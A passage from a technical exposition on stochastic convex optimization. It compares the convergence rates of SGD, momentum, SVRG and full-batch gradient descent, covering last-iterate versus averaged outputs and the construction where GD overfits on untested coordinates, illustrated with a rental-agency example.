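Real rents seldom follow a formula exactly, but the noise may be small. For one pass over fresh examples, the average iterate has a rate of order 1/n + σ⋆/√n, where σ⋆² is the average squared length of the gradient at w⋆. It ranges from 1/n without noise to 1/√n when σ⋆ is constant. Attia and colleagues also attribute this bound to Srebro and colleagues.

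Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, prove a similar guarantee for several passes with momentum. Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, multiplies it by a number b between 0 and 1 at each step, and moves along that sum. Each gradient eventually moves the parameter by η/(1 − b) in total, so the effective horizon is H = ηT/(1 − b). For smooth convex losses that are never negative, the averaged iterate attains

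1/n if F(w⋆) is below 1/n, and √(F(w⋆)/n) otherwise.

If the best weights have a risk of 0.01, the rate for 10,000 flats is 0.001.

The theorem allows any sufficiently large number of steps T, but the step size must shrink as T grows, so that H stays at order n in the low-noise case and at order √(n/F(w⋆)) otherwise. If the step size does not shrink, the general bound, like Lei and Ying's, contains a term H/n² even when F(w⋆) = 0. Momentum does not improve the rate and can worsen the stability bound by a factor of up to (1 − b)^{−3/2}, or about 32 at b = 0.9.

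The noise F(w⋆) appears because the stability bound contains the training loss itself, not its excess over the minimum. Lei and colleagues point out that smoothness alone cannot justify replacing the training loss with its excess. If it could, the rate would be 1/n for every smooth convex problem, and the biased coin is a counterexample.

Variance reduction removes the noise of the random draws instead. The best-known method, SVRG, regularly computes the full gradient at a reference point v and uses it to correct each step:

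∇f(w; z_i) − ∇f(v; z_i) + ∇F_S(v).

As w and v approach the empirical minimiser, this correction makes the steps shrink even when individual gradients do not. On realizable data the individual gradients vanish anyway, so SVRG helps less. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *Learning Theory of the SVRG* that with about n steps its excess risk is of order √(F(w_1)/n), which depends on the risk at the starting point, not on the noise. For an agency that starts far from good weights, this guarantee gives only a 1/√n rate, even if one solution fits its data perfectly.

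The general theorem gives a stronger bound with different settings. If F(w⋆) = 0, running √n rounds of n steps each, with η of order 1/√n, makes every term of the bound order 1/n. For 10,000 flats, this means 100 rounds with a step size of about 0.01, so the horizon ηT is about 10,000. Beyond a horizon of n, the SVRG bound also grows like ηT/n².

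## How the choice of output, last iterate or average, changes the rate

The guarantee of order 1/√n for one pass of SGD applies to the average of the iterates, not to the last one. Choosing between the two changed only the constants on the quadratic with random signs. For losses with kinks and for strongly convex losses, it can change the rate by a factor of log T, where T = n for one pass. With 10,000 flats, log T is 9.2.

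### A guarantee for the last iterate

The fresh-sample argument measures the distance to w⋆, but it also works for any earlier iterate w_k. The starting distance is then zero, so the average expected risk of w_k, …, w_T exceeds the expected risk of w_k by at most η/2. Let A_s be the average expected risk of the last s iterates. Applying the argument with k = T − s and rearranging gives

A_s ≤ A_{s+1} + η/(2s).

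Chaining these inequalities from s = T − 1 down to s = 1 leads from the average over the whole run to the last iterate:

E[F(w_T)] − F(w⋆) ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2 + (η/2)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)).

The sum in brackets is about log T. With η = 1/√T and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.059, compared with 0.01 for the average. Shamir and Zhang used this kind of argument to prove the rate log T/√T in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012). They left open whether the logarithm was necessary.

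### A noiseless run that climbs at every step

Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, showed that it is. Every example in their instance has the same loss, so chance plays no part. The loss is the maximum of T + 1 linear functions in T dimensions:

f(w) = max over i of ⟨h_i, w⟩, with h_i = (a_1, …, a_{i−1}, −b_i, 0, …, 0).

The last vector, h_{T+1}, has no negative entry. Harvey and colleagues use steps of size c/√t and let b_i grow like √i, so that the product of step size and b_i stays constant. With a constant step size η, a single value b is enough. Here b = 0.8 and a_j = 0.4/(T − j + 1), which keeps the slope below 1.

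The minimum of f is 0, at w = 0. If f(w) were negative, every ⟨h_i, w⟩ would be negative. The condition ⟨h_1, w⟩ < 0 requires w_1 > 0, then ⟨h_2, w⟩ < 0 requires w_2 > 0, and so on. But if all coordinates are positive, ⟨h_{T+1}, w⟩ is positive too, so f cannot be negative. SGD therefore starts at a minimizer, and no step can reduce f.

The iterate moves because f has a kink at 0, where all the linear functions are equal, and the instance returns the gradient of the first one, h_1. The step −ηh_1 increases the first coordinate. At the new point, h_1 gives a negative value and all the others tie at a small positive value, so the next gradient is h_2. The step −ηh_2 decreases the first coordinate slightly and increases the second. For T = 4 and η = 1/2, the run is as follows.

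| Iterate | Position | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| w_2 | (0.40, 0, 0, 0) | 0.040 |
| w_3 | (0.35, 0.40, 0, 0) | 0.088 |
| w_4 | (0.30, 0.33, 0.40, 0) | 0.154 |
| w_5 | (0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.281 |

In one dimension, a step up a slope is followed by a step back down. Here each step goes up in a new direction, and the later steps undo less than half of it. At the end, coordinate j is still at least ηb/2, and it adds a_j times its value to the risk. The a_j are proportional to 1/T, 1/(T − 1), …, 1/2, 1, so the total contains a harmonic sum. Exactly, it is

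f(w_{T+1}) = 0.16η·[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) + (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/T²)] ≈ 0.16η·(log T + 2.2).

For T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the last iterate has an excess risk of 0.018, while the average of the iterates in the same run has an excess risk of about 0.24η, or 0.0024. The excess risk of the iterate is 0.009 after 9,900 steps and doubles in the last 100.

Harvey and colleagues prove a lower bound of log T/(32√T) on the last iterate's error for steps of size 1/√t. At T = 10,000 this is 0.0029, below the 0.01 guaranteed for the average, and it would not exceed the average's 1/√T guarantee until T reached about 10¹⁴. However, the calculation above shows that the gap already exists at ordinary sample sizes. The construction also doesn't need an adversary to choose among tied gradients. Adding a tiny constant to each linear function, largest for h_1 and decreasing from there, breaks every tie in the required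 order.

Averaging only a few iterates at the end doesn't help much, because any weighted average of the last k iterates still has an error of at least log(T/k)/(32√T). Averaging the last 100 of 10,000 iterates halves the logarithm in this bound, and averaging a constant fraction of the run reduces it to a constant.

### When the full average is the worse choice

The roles can reverse for strongly convex losses, where the best possible rate is 1/T and the usual step size is proportional to 1/t. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, gave an example that reduces to one dimension:

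f(w; z) = w²/2 + zw, for w in [0, 1], with z uniform between −1 and 3.

The agency might use such an interval for a weight that cannot sensibly be negative. The mean of z is 1, so F(w) = w²/2 + w and the best parameter is w⋆ = 0, at the edge of the interval. Most steps push w down to 0, where the projection stops it. But with probability 1/8, z is below −1/2, and a step of size 1/t then leaves w at 1/(2t) or higher. Since w is never negative,

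E[w_{t+1}] ≥ (1/8)·1/(2t) = 1/(16t).

The excess risk is at least w, so the average of all T iterates has an expected excess risk of at least about log T/(16T). Averaging usually reduces noise because errors in opposite directions cancel, but here all errors have the same sign, so the large errors of the early iterates remain in the average.

The constant 1/16 is pessimistic. Near 0 the run behaves like a random walk with a barrier, and solving for its long-run mean gives E[w_t] ≈ 0.2/t. At T = 10,000 the last iterate therefore has an expected excess risk of about 0.00002, and the full average about 0.0002. If we average only the second half of the run, we get

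(2/T)·0.2·(1/(T/2) + … + 1/T) ≈ (0.4·log 2)/T ≈ 0.28/T.

The sum of 1/t is about log T over the whole run but about log 2 over the second half, for any T. The log T term comes from the early iterates, so dropping them removes it.

Rakhlin and colleagues prove that averaging the last half of the iterates gives a 1/T rate for every strongly convex problem. After T/2 steps the expected squared distance to w⋆ is of order 1/T, so the second half has no large initial error to average away. If the curvature is at least 1 and the mean squared gradient at most 1, the expected excess risk of this average is at most 7.5/T.

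They also construct a version with the minimum inside the interval, since a minimum at the edge may look artificial. The loss rises with slope 1 to the right of 0 and slope 7 to the left. A step that crosses to the left leads to a large step back to the right, so the steep side acts like the edge. If the average loss is smooth around its minimum, this cannot happen, and both the last iterate and the full average reach 1/T.

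The last iterate can also fall short of the optimal rate in the strongly convex case. Harvey and colleagues add ½‖w‖² to their linear functions and obtain an instance on which the last iterate has an error of at least log T/(4T). The table gives the worst-case rates with the standard step sizes and their values at T = 10,000, without constants.

| Output | Convex losses with kinks | Strongly convex losses with kinks |
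|---|---|---|
| Average of all iterates | 1/√T (0.01) | log T/T (0.0009) |
| Average of the last half | 1/√T (0.01) | 1/T (0.0001) |
| Last iterate | log T/√T (0.09) | log T/T (0.0009) |

### Step sizes that repair the last iterate

The simplest fix is to use a smaller constant step size. In the upper bound above, the logarithm multiplies η, so dividing η by about √log T balances the terms and gives a rate of √(log T/T). At T = 10,000, this lowers the bound from 0.059 to 0.033.

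Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli (2019), in *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal*, removed the logarithm by shrinking the step size near the end of the run. Their schedule keeps the step size constant for the first half of the run, then uses half that size for the next quarter, a quarter of it for the next eighth, and so on. With 10,000 steps, the step size could be 0.01 for the first 5,000, 0.005 for the next 2,500 and 0.0025 for the next 1,250.

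The chain of inequalities shows roughly why this works. Going from the average of the last 2s iterates to the average of the last s adds about 0.35η to the bound on the excess risk. A run of 10,000 iterations has about 13 such halvings, and with a constant step each adds the same amount. If the step also halves each time, the added terms form a geometric series with a bounded sum.

Their guarantee is 15/√T times the diameter of the allowed set, or 0.3 for the unit ball at T = 10,000. This is worse than the 0.059 for a constant step, and stays worse until T is about 10²⁵. The constants come from the proof, however, and in their simulations the new schedule significantly improved the last iterate. Zamani and Glineur later proved a bound of 1/√T, with a constant of 1, for GD with steps that decrease linearly to zero.

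All of these schedules depend on T. Jain and colleagues conjectured that this is unavoidable, and Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved it in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. No infinite sequence of step sizes fixed in advance can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log T/T) at every T, even for GD without noise. The proof begins with two one-dimensional losses. On one, the iterate lands on a kink and takes its last step up the steep side, so the error can be as large as that step. On the other, a flat quadratic, the error is at least about 1/(30S), where S is the sum of the steps. The step sizes in a good sequence must therefore stay within logarithmic factors of 1/√t, and the proof then adapts Harvey and colleagues' construction to any such sequence.

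They also show that SGD with steps proportional to 1/√(t log t) attains the rate √(log T/T). This refutes a stronger conjecture by Jain and colleagues that log T/√T is the best possible rate without knowing T. If SGD may stop only at powers of two, restarting a schedule like that of Jain and colleagues at each power gives the optimal rate at those times. It is open whether any step-size sequence can be optimal at more than a vanishing share of stopping times.

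### The role of dimension

Harvey and colleagues' construction needs as many dimensions as steps. Liu and Lu (2021), in *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate*, need fewer because they add the zero function to the maximum, which makes 0 a valid gradient at the starting point. The run stays there for T − d steps, then takes the d climbing steps, and ends with an error of order log d/√T. With 10,000 steps and 100 dimensions, the error on the constant-step instance above is 0.011 instead of 0.018.

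A conjecture by Koren and Segal from 2020 held that log d/√T was the correct rate for fixed d. Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method*, refuted it. For GD without noise, with the best constant step size, the worst-case error of the last iterate is of order

√(min{d, log T}/T).

In any fixed dimension there is no logarithm of T, but the dependence on d is √d once T exceeds e^d. The difference from the conjecture is hard to see at realistic sizes. At d = 20, √d is 4.5 and log d is 3.0, and the formula gives √d only when T exceeds 480 million.

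Their upper bound uses the fact that in d dimensions, at most d vectors can all point uphill and form obtuse angles with each other. If the last iterate were worse than the best one by much more than dη, one could pick more than d earlier iterates such that the vectors from them to the last iterate had both properties, which is impossible.

With noise, the last iterate can have an error of order log T/√T in one dimension, as Beretta, Cesari and colleagues show in *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026). Their loss is max{w, 0}, which is flat on the negative side. When j steps remain, the noise has a chance of order 1/j² of moving the iterate a distance of order ηj up the slope, too far to return before the end. Each j contributes a term of order η/j to the expected error, and summing over j gives the logarithm.

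This instance falls outside the learning problem of the earlier sections. Its noise must depend either on the time or on the position within the flat part. If it depends on the time, the examples do not all come from one distribution. It cannot depend on the position if every example has a convex loss. The slope of a convex loss never decreases from left to right, so if the average slope is 0 throughout an interval, the slope of each example must be constant there. The same paper proves that the last iterate attains 1/√T in one dimension when the noise has the same distribution at every time and position, which is the case for losses of the form f(w) + zw. Neither result determines the last iterate's rate for other convex losses in one dimension.

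Expected error also does not describe how the error behaves along a single run. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) gives a two-dimensional problem with kinks on which no rate much faster than t^(−1/4) holds with probability one as the run continues. The result assumes only that the mean squared gradient is bounded, which allows rare, very large gradients. For bounded noise, Harvey and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order log T·log(1/δ)/√T with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking δ = 1/T² gives a rate of log²T/√T along almost every run.

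### Smooth losses and data without noise

All known instances that force an extra logarithmic factor in the last iterate's rate are nonsmooth, and nobody has shown that this factor is unavoidable for smooth convex losses. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (2025) proves the rate log T/√T without assuming a uniform bound on the noise and leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary.

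In the realizable case, the average achieves a rate of 1/T with a constant step size η, but for a long time the guarantees for the last iterate were much weaker. Attia and colleagues proved a rate of T^{−(1−βη/2)}, up to logarithms, which is only 1/√T at η = 1/β. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, improved this to log³T/T for every constant step size below 2/β.

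The proof compares the run with a copy that skips h consecutive steps. The examples are independent, so the copy has the same distribution as the original run h steps earlier. The copy also stays close to the original, because gradient steps on smooth convex losses never move two points farther apart. The size of the gradients therefore cannot change much over h steps, and only about log T values of h are needed to relate the last iterate to the average. The constant in the theorem is 1,056. With β = 1, η = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the bound falls below ½, the largest possible excess risk, only after about 11 million steps.

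For squared errors the logarithms are unnecessary. SGD on exact linear data, with η = 1/β and examples scaled to equal length, is the Kaczmarz algorithm of 1937, which at each step changes the weights just enough to predict the current flat's rent exactly. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, proved that the algorithm's last iterate attains a rate of 1/T, improving on the previous best of T^(−3/4). Gemini's incomplete proof contained the key inequality, which ChatGPT then proved. Schliserman and Koren extended the 1/T rate to all constant step sizes below 2/β.

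### Whether the logarithm matters in practice

The choice between the last iterate and the average matters a good deal in the worst case. Since the error falls like 1/√T, making up for a factor of 9.2 takes about 85 times as many examples, or 850,000 flats instead of 10,000. But the bad case for the last iterate requires the run to meet a new kink at nearly every step, in a new direction and in the right order, and there is no reason to expect real data to be arranged this way.

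The experiments of Rakhlin and colleagues suggest the same. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers whose loss has a kink, on three real datasets. The average of all iterates did worst on all three. The last iterate was slightly better than the average of the last half on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. On their artificial problem with a kink at the minimum, the last iterate also reached the 1/T rate, but its results varied more between runs.

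Dereziński and Dong write that averaging is hardly ever used in practice, for example in training language models. The agency can protect against the worst case with little effort, either by letting the step size fall towards the end of the pass or by keeping a running average of the weights over the second half, which requires storing only one extra copy of them.

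## Full-batch gradient descent and coordinates the sample never tests

On the instance where the last iterate's error is larger by a factor of log T, each step moves along a new coordinate, and averaging the iterates removes that factor. Averaging does not help full-batch GD when the sample contains no information about the new coordinates. GD can then fit the sample almost perfectly and still have an excess risk of constant order.

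At the usual settings T = n and η = 1/√n, the upper bound of Bassily and colleagues for nonsmooth losses is vacuous for GD, because its first term, η√T, equals 1. Amir and colleagues proved that GD can have constant excess risk at these settings, while one-pass SGD never does. They combined two older examples. The first has empirical risk minimisers with high population risk, but GD never reaches them. GD travels far from its starting point on the second, but ends at a point with low population risk.

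### Fields that are blank in every file

Suppose the agency wants to describe the city's typical flat by d measurements, but each of its files has a random half of the fields blank. A file is then a vector z of zeros and ones, with z(k) = 1 if field k has a value and z(k) = 0 if it is blank, each with probability ½. To keep the example simple, let every value that does appear be 0, the city's average. The agency's description is a vector w in the unit ball, and its loss on a file is the sum of the squared errors over the fields that have a value:

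g(w; z) = z(1)·w(1)² + … + z(d)·w(d)².

Each field has a value half of the time, so the population risk is ½‖w‖² and the best description is w = 0.

With three files and 32 fields, any given field is blank in all three files with probability 1/8. On average there are four such fields, called untested coordinates, and the chance that there are none is 1.4%. If field 5 is untested, the agency can set w(5) to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. This description has an empirical risk of 0, so it is an ERM, but its population risk is ½.

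The example comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who use the square root of g as the loss. They show that with 2ⁿ fields, a sample of size n leaves at least one field untested with probability above 63%, whatever n is. With infinitely many fields, a single fixed problem almost surely has an untested field at every n. The biased coin, in contrast, becomes easy once n is large.

GD does not necessarily find a bad ERM when one exists. At w = 0 the gradient of g is zero on every file, so GD starts at the best parameter and stays there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also add a tiny term that pulls every coordinate towards 1, which makes the minimiser of the empirical risk unique and bad. GD must then overfit eventually, but the pull is so weak that this takes extremely long. For a loss of this kind, Amir and colleagues prove that the excess risk is of constant order only when the horizon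 ηT exceeds about 8·4ⁿ, which is nearly 9 trillion for 20 files. Burla and Livni's instance for long training has since reduced the required horizon to order n^{1.5}, or about 90 for 20 files, but this is still longer than the usual stopping horizon of √n.

### A push that sends GD through new coordinates

The second example shows how GD can travel far within a short horizon. Bassily and colleagues use two kinds of example. An ordinary one has the loss

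max{0, w(1) − ν, …, w(d) − ν},

where ν is a tiny positive number. A special one has a linear loss with a very small slope that pushes every coordinate up by the same amount. If the sample contains only ordinary examples, GD stays at 0, where the loss is flat.

If the special example replaces one ordinary example, the first step raises all coordinates slightly, just enough to exceed ν. They then tie for the maximum, and the gradient at such a tie can be that of the first coordinate alone. The second step therefore lowers w(1) by almost η, far below zero. The remaining coordinates still tie, so the third step lowers w(2), the fourth lowers w(3), and so on.

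After T steps, about T coordinates are at −η, so the last iterate is about η√T from the start. The average of the iterates is about 0.58·η√T from the start, because the coordinates that GD lowered first stay at −η for almost the whole run. Replacing one of the n examples therefore changes the output by order η√T. This matches the η√T term in the stability bound, so a better stability analysis cannot remove that term.

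However, this construction does not show overfitting, because GD has moved from one good parameter to another. At the end of the run, every important coordinate is negative, so the loss on an ordinary example is 0, in both the training sample and new data.

### Why adding the two losses is not enough

The obvious next step is to give every file the sum of the two losses, with a tiny upward push on all coordinates:

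f(w; z) = g(w; z) − γ·(w(1) + … + w(d)) + max{0, w(1), …, w(d)}.

GD again begins by raising all coordinates and then lowers field 1. But with probability 7/8, at least one of the three files has a value for field 1, and g then pulls the field back toward 0. If two of the three files have a value for it and η = 0.1, each step shrinks the error by 13%, leaving 24% after ten steps. Errors last only in untested fields, and GD takes the fields in numerical order, whether or not they are untested. With n files, only about one step in 2ⁿ therefore lands on an untested field, which is about one in a million for 20 files.

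A tie-breaking rule cannot choose a coordinate because it is untested. When all the coordinates tie for the maximum, the subgradient can point to any of them, but the choice for each example may depend only on w and that example. Whether a coordinate is untested depends on all n examples together.

### A drift that marks the untested fields

Amir and colleagues solve the problem by putting the information into the push. Each file gets its own linear term γ⟨v_z, w⟩, where γ is tiny and

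v_z(k) = −1/(2n) if field k is blank in the file, and +1 if it has a value.

A blank field thus pushes upward very weakly, and a field with a value pushes downward 2n times as strongly. One value outweighs up to n − 1 blanks, so the average push over the sample is upward only for fields that are blank in every file. The averages for three files and 32 fields are as follows.

| Files with a value for the field | Expected number of fields | Average of v_z(k) | First step of GD |
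|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1/6 | up |
| 1 | 12 | 2/9 | down |
| 2 | 12 | 11/18 | down |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | down |

After one step, the untested fields, and no others, are above zero. No single file is enough to identify them, but the average gradient over all files is, and GD computes that average at every step.

The full loss has three parts:

f(w; z) = √(z(1)·h(w(1))² + … + z(d)·h(w(d))²) + γ⟨v_z, w⟩ + max{0, w(1) − ε_1, …, w(d) − ε_d}.

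The numbers ε_1 < ε_2 < … < ε_d are positive and smaller than the height to which the first step raises the untested fields. They break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered field, so the gradient is unique at every point GD visits. The function h(a) is 0 for a above a small negative threshold −c, and a + c below it.

The drift lowers the tested fields slightly. The square root has a kink at zero, with slope 1 even for the smallest error, so without the threshold the first part would produce a full step of size η and scatter the tested fields. Amir and colleagues set c to twice the largest distance the drift can cover in T steps, so the tested fields never reach the threshold.

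Suppose coordinates 5, 11, 18 and 30 are the untested ones and η = 0.4. The table omits terms of order γ.

| Iterate | Position | Empirical risk | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w_2 | untested fields slightly above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w_3 | field 5 at −0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| w_4 | fields 5 and 11 at −0.4 | 0 | 0.34 |
| w_5 | fields 5, 11 and 18 at −0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| w_6 | all four at −0.4 | 0 | 0.54 |

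From w_2 onwards, the untested coordinates that GD has not yet lowered tie for the largest value, up to the tie-breakers. Each step lowers the one with the smallest index. After w_6 no coordinate is above zero and the maximum is flat, so only the drift remains and GD practically stops. The empirical risk does not reveal the problem.

### Counting the untested fields

For GD to go wrong at every step, the sample needs about T untested fields. Let K be their number. Each field is untested with probability 2⁻ⁿ, independently of the others, so K has mean μ = d/2ⁿ and variance at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation by the variance divided by the square of the deviation:

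P(|K − μ| ≥ μ/2) ≤ μ/(μ/2)² = 4/μ.

If μ is at least 16, K therefore lies between μ/2 and 3μ/2 with probability at least 3/4. If μ is also at least 2T, then at least T fields are untested with that probability. The example has 32 fields and μ = 4, so it illustrates the path but does not meet the condition μ ≥ 16. Amir and colleagues assume d ≥ T·2ⁿ⁺⁵, which is always enough to meet both conditions.

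When η√T is larger than 1, GD would leave the unit ball if it lowered a new field at every step. The proof therefore uses fewer fields, with K between 1/(6η²) and 3/(4η²). GD lowers all K of them and stops at a distance between 0.41 and 0.87 from the start.

### From distance to excess risk

Suppose GD has lowered j untested fields by η each. A new file has values for about j/2 of these fields, and its loss is η times the square root of that number, or about η√(j/2). The expected length of a random vector is at least the length of its expected value. The expected error vector has j entries of size η/2, so the population risk is at least ½η√j for every j.

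For the last iterate, j is about T, so the excess risk is about 0.71·η√T. The average iterate is at a distance of 0.58·η√T, so its excess risk is about 0.41·η√T. With η = 1/√T, the average iterate's excess risk is about 0.41 for any T.

Amir and colleagues prove that the average has expected excess risk of at least (1/16)·min{η√T, 1/3}. One line of their proof drops a factor of 2, but the bound still holds with the constant 1/16 after correction. Their theorem allows a loss with slope up to 3, but the slope of their loss is at most about √2, because the first part of the loss acts only on negative coordinates and the last part only on positive ones. Rescaling the loss to slope 1 lowers 0.41·η√T to 0.20·η√T.

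Without the square root, the same path would give a weaker result. The squared loss g has a population risk of ½η²T at the last iterate. This is also of constant order when η = 1/√T, so it is enough to show that GD can fail at the usual step size. But at smaller steps the squared loss gives a much lower risk than the square root. If η√T = 0.1, the risk is 0.005 with the squared loss and 0.07 with the square root. Only the square root matches the upper bound at every step size, which matters when we ask how many steps GD needs.

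### The full bound and the number of steps

The second term of the lower bound, 1/(ηT), is for training that stops too early. Amir and colleagues prove it with a noiseless loss, the largest error over the coordinates:

f(w) = max over k of |w(k) − a_k|,

with every target a_k close to 1/√d. Each step changes only one coordinate, by η, so after T steps the absolute values of the coordinates sum to at most ηT. With d about 18 to 36 times (ηT)², this is too little for all the coordinates, and some coordinate still has an error of at least 1/(36ηT). The flat noiseless quadratic gives a bound of the same order in one dimension.

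Choosing whichever instance is worse for the given settings, they obtain the following theorem. For every η, T and n, and every d ≥ T·2ⁿ⁺⁵ + 20η²T², there are a convex Lipschitz loss and a distribution such that

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≥ c · min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}.

To bring the excess risk down to ε, GD must make both terms at most of order ε. Leaving out constants, 1/(ηT) ≤ ε requires η ≥ 1/(εT). Inserting this into η√T ≤ ε gives 1/(ε√T) ≤ ε, and so

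T ≥ 1/ε⁴.

One-pass SGD needs only 1/ε² steps. The squared loss would have given η²T instead of η√T, so the same calculation would have shown only that GD needs 1/ε³ steps.

With the theorem's small constants, 1/16 and 1/36, the required number of steps is 1/(330,000·ε⁴), which exceeds SGD's guarantee of 1/ε² steps only when ε is below 0.002. The direct calculation, with the flat quadratic for the second term, gives a larger requirement of about 0.0017/ε⁴ steps. For ε = 0.01 that is 170,000 steps, against 10,000 for SGD. For ε = 0.001 it is 1.7 billion against one million.

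Amir and colleagues also show that GD with a standard step-size schedule still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps when a penalty on ‖w‖² is added to the empirical risk.

The bound does not depend on the sample size n, so more files do not help if the number of fields can grow fast enough with them. With 20 files and 20 steps, the first part of the condition on d alone requires 671 million fields, and for the agency's 10,000 files the required number has more than 3,000 digits. With T = n, a model with a million weights meets the condition T·2ⁿ⁺⁵ ≤ d only for up to 11 examples. This exponential dimension is specific to this construction. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, shows that GD still needs 1/ε⁴ steps as soon as the dimension exceeds the sample size.

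Bassily and colleagues point out that a random starting point would probably keep GD off the harmful path in their stability example. The instance of Amir and colleagues seems to share this weakness, because the drift that marks the untested coordinates is minute. Random differences between the coordinates at the start would hide it if they were much larger.

### Smaller steps restore the 1/√n rate

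GD can still learn from the same amount of data as SGD. With T = n² and η = n^{−3/2}, all three terms of the upper bound equal 1/√n. The table shows these terms for n = 10,000, without constants.

| Steps T | Step size η | η√T | 1/(ηT) | ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
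| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Small steps help because T steps of size η move GD a distance of ηT if they all point in the same direction, but only η√T if each is along a different coordinate. With 100 million steps of size one millionth, GD can still move a distance of 100 in a useful direction, which is enough to cross the ball. If every step instead goes along a new untested coordinate, GD moves only 0.01, so it can no longer get far along the harmful path, even though that path still exists.

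GD therefore needs more steps than SGD, but not more examples. With 10,000 files, both methods can reach an excess risk of order 0.01. The difference in computing time is larger than the difference in steps, because each GD step computes a gradient for every file. One-pass SGD computes 10⁴ gradients, and GD with these settings computes 10¹². Bassily and colleagues prove the same rate for SGD that makes n passes with a step size of order n^{−3/2}, which takes 10⁸ gradients here.

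They also remark that a constant step size cannot recover the optimal rate when T grows faster than n², which is true of the step size in their calculation, η = 1/(4√(Tn)), but not in general. Keeping ηT at √n is enough to keep the whole bound at order 1/√n, even for the 10¹⁰ steps in the last row of the table.

Varying the step size does not reduce the number of steps in their bound. In the error terms, √(η_1² + … + η_T²) replaces η√T, and η_1 + … + η_T replaces ηT. For both terms to be at most 1/√n, the sum of the steps must be at least √n and the root of the sum of squares at most 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √T times that root, so T must again be at least n². The theorem of Amir and colleagues covers only constant steps, but their path works the same way with varying steps if γ is small enough, and the last iterate then ends at a distance of about √(η_1²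 + … + η_T²).

Burla and Livni note that when ηT < √n, the term ηT/n is smaller than 1/(ηT), so the worst-case excess risk of GD is exactly of order η√T + 1/(ηT). At longer horizons, their lower bound and the upper bound still differ, so the exact order of the risk is unknown when training continues far beyond the best horizon.

### Why one-pass SGD is safe on the same data

One-pass SGD with T = n and η = 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n on every convex Lipschitz problem, so also on this one. Here we can calculate a better constant. The fresh-sample argument bounds the average excess risk of the iterates by

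‖w_1 − w⋆‖²/(2ηn) + (η/2)·(average squared length of the gradients).

SGD starts at 0, which is the best parameter up to terms of the size of γ, so the first part vanishes. The squared length of a gradient is at most about 2. SGD's excess risk is therefore at most about η, or 0.01 for 10,000 files, while GD with the same step size and number of steps has an excess risk of 0.41.

The first steps show why. SGD's first step uses one file and raises the fields that are blank in it, about half of all fields. The second step lowers one of these, say field 2, by η. A blank in one file does not make field 2 untested, and the third file has a value for it with probability ½. If it does, the loss on that file is η, and the gradient sends field 2 back to where it was. SGD goes on lowering new fields, but gradients on new files keep correcting these errors. The population risk is at least ½‖w‖, so the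 bound on the excess risk also limits SGD's average distance from 0 to at most about 2η.

GD has no such correction because it uses the same n examples at every step. A coordinate that none of them tests stays untested however many steps GD takes.

This protection requires that w_t be computed without the file used at step t. If the gradient at a tie could depend on files that SGD has not used yet, it could point to a field that is blank in the whole sample. No file in the pass would correct the error, and SGD would fail as GD does. This is another reason the instance has tie-breakers and a separate drift for each file.

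Uniform stability does not explain why one-pass SGD has small excess risk. Bassily and colleagues show that SGD that samples with replacement is unstable on the same functions as GD. In n steps it has a 63% chance of drawing the special example at least once, which then pushes it along the same path through new coordinates. Replacing one example therefore changes the output by order η√n, which is a constant at η = 1/√n. One pass can also leave a large generalisation gap on the instance of Koren and colleagues, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that such a gap can occur in a dimension only slightly larger than n.

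SGD's advantage over GD is also a worst-case result. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies single-index models, where the output depends on the input only through its projection onto one unknown direction. On these non-convex problems, GD can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD needs a factor of log d more.

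## Lower bounds for regularised and other full-batch methods

On the files with blank fields, GD fails because no file pulls an untested coordinate back towards zero. A penalty on the length of w would do so. Instead of F_S, the agency can minimise the regularised objective

F_λ(w) = F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Weight on an untested coordinate, which costs nothing under F_S, now has a price. The exact minimiser of F_λ does learn well, but GD only comes near it, and it has to come much nearer than one might expect.

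### What the exact minimiser achieves

Replace one of the n examples, and suppose the minimiser of the regularised objective moves from ŵ to ŵ′. Because of the penalty, each of the two objectives is at least (λ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² higher at the other's minimiser than at its own. When we add these two inequalities, everything cancels except the losses on the two exchanged examples. For losses with slope at most 1, these contribute at most (2/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖, so

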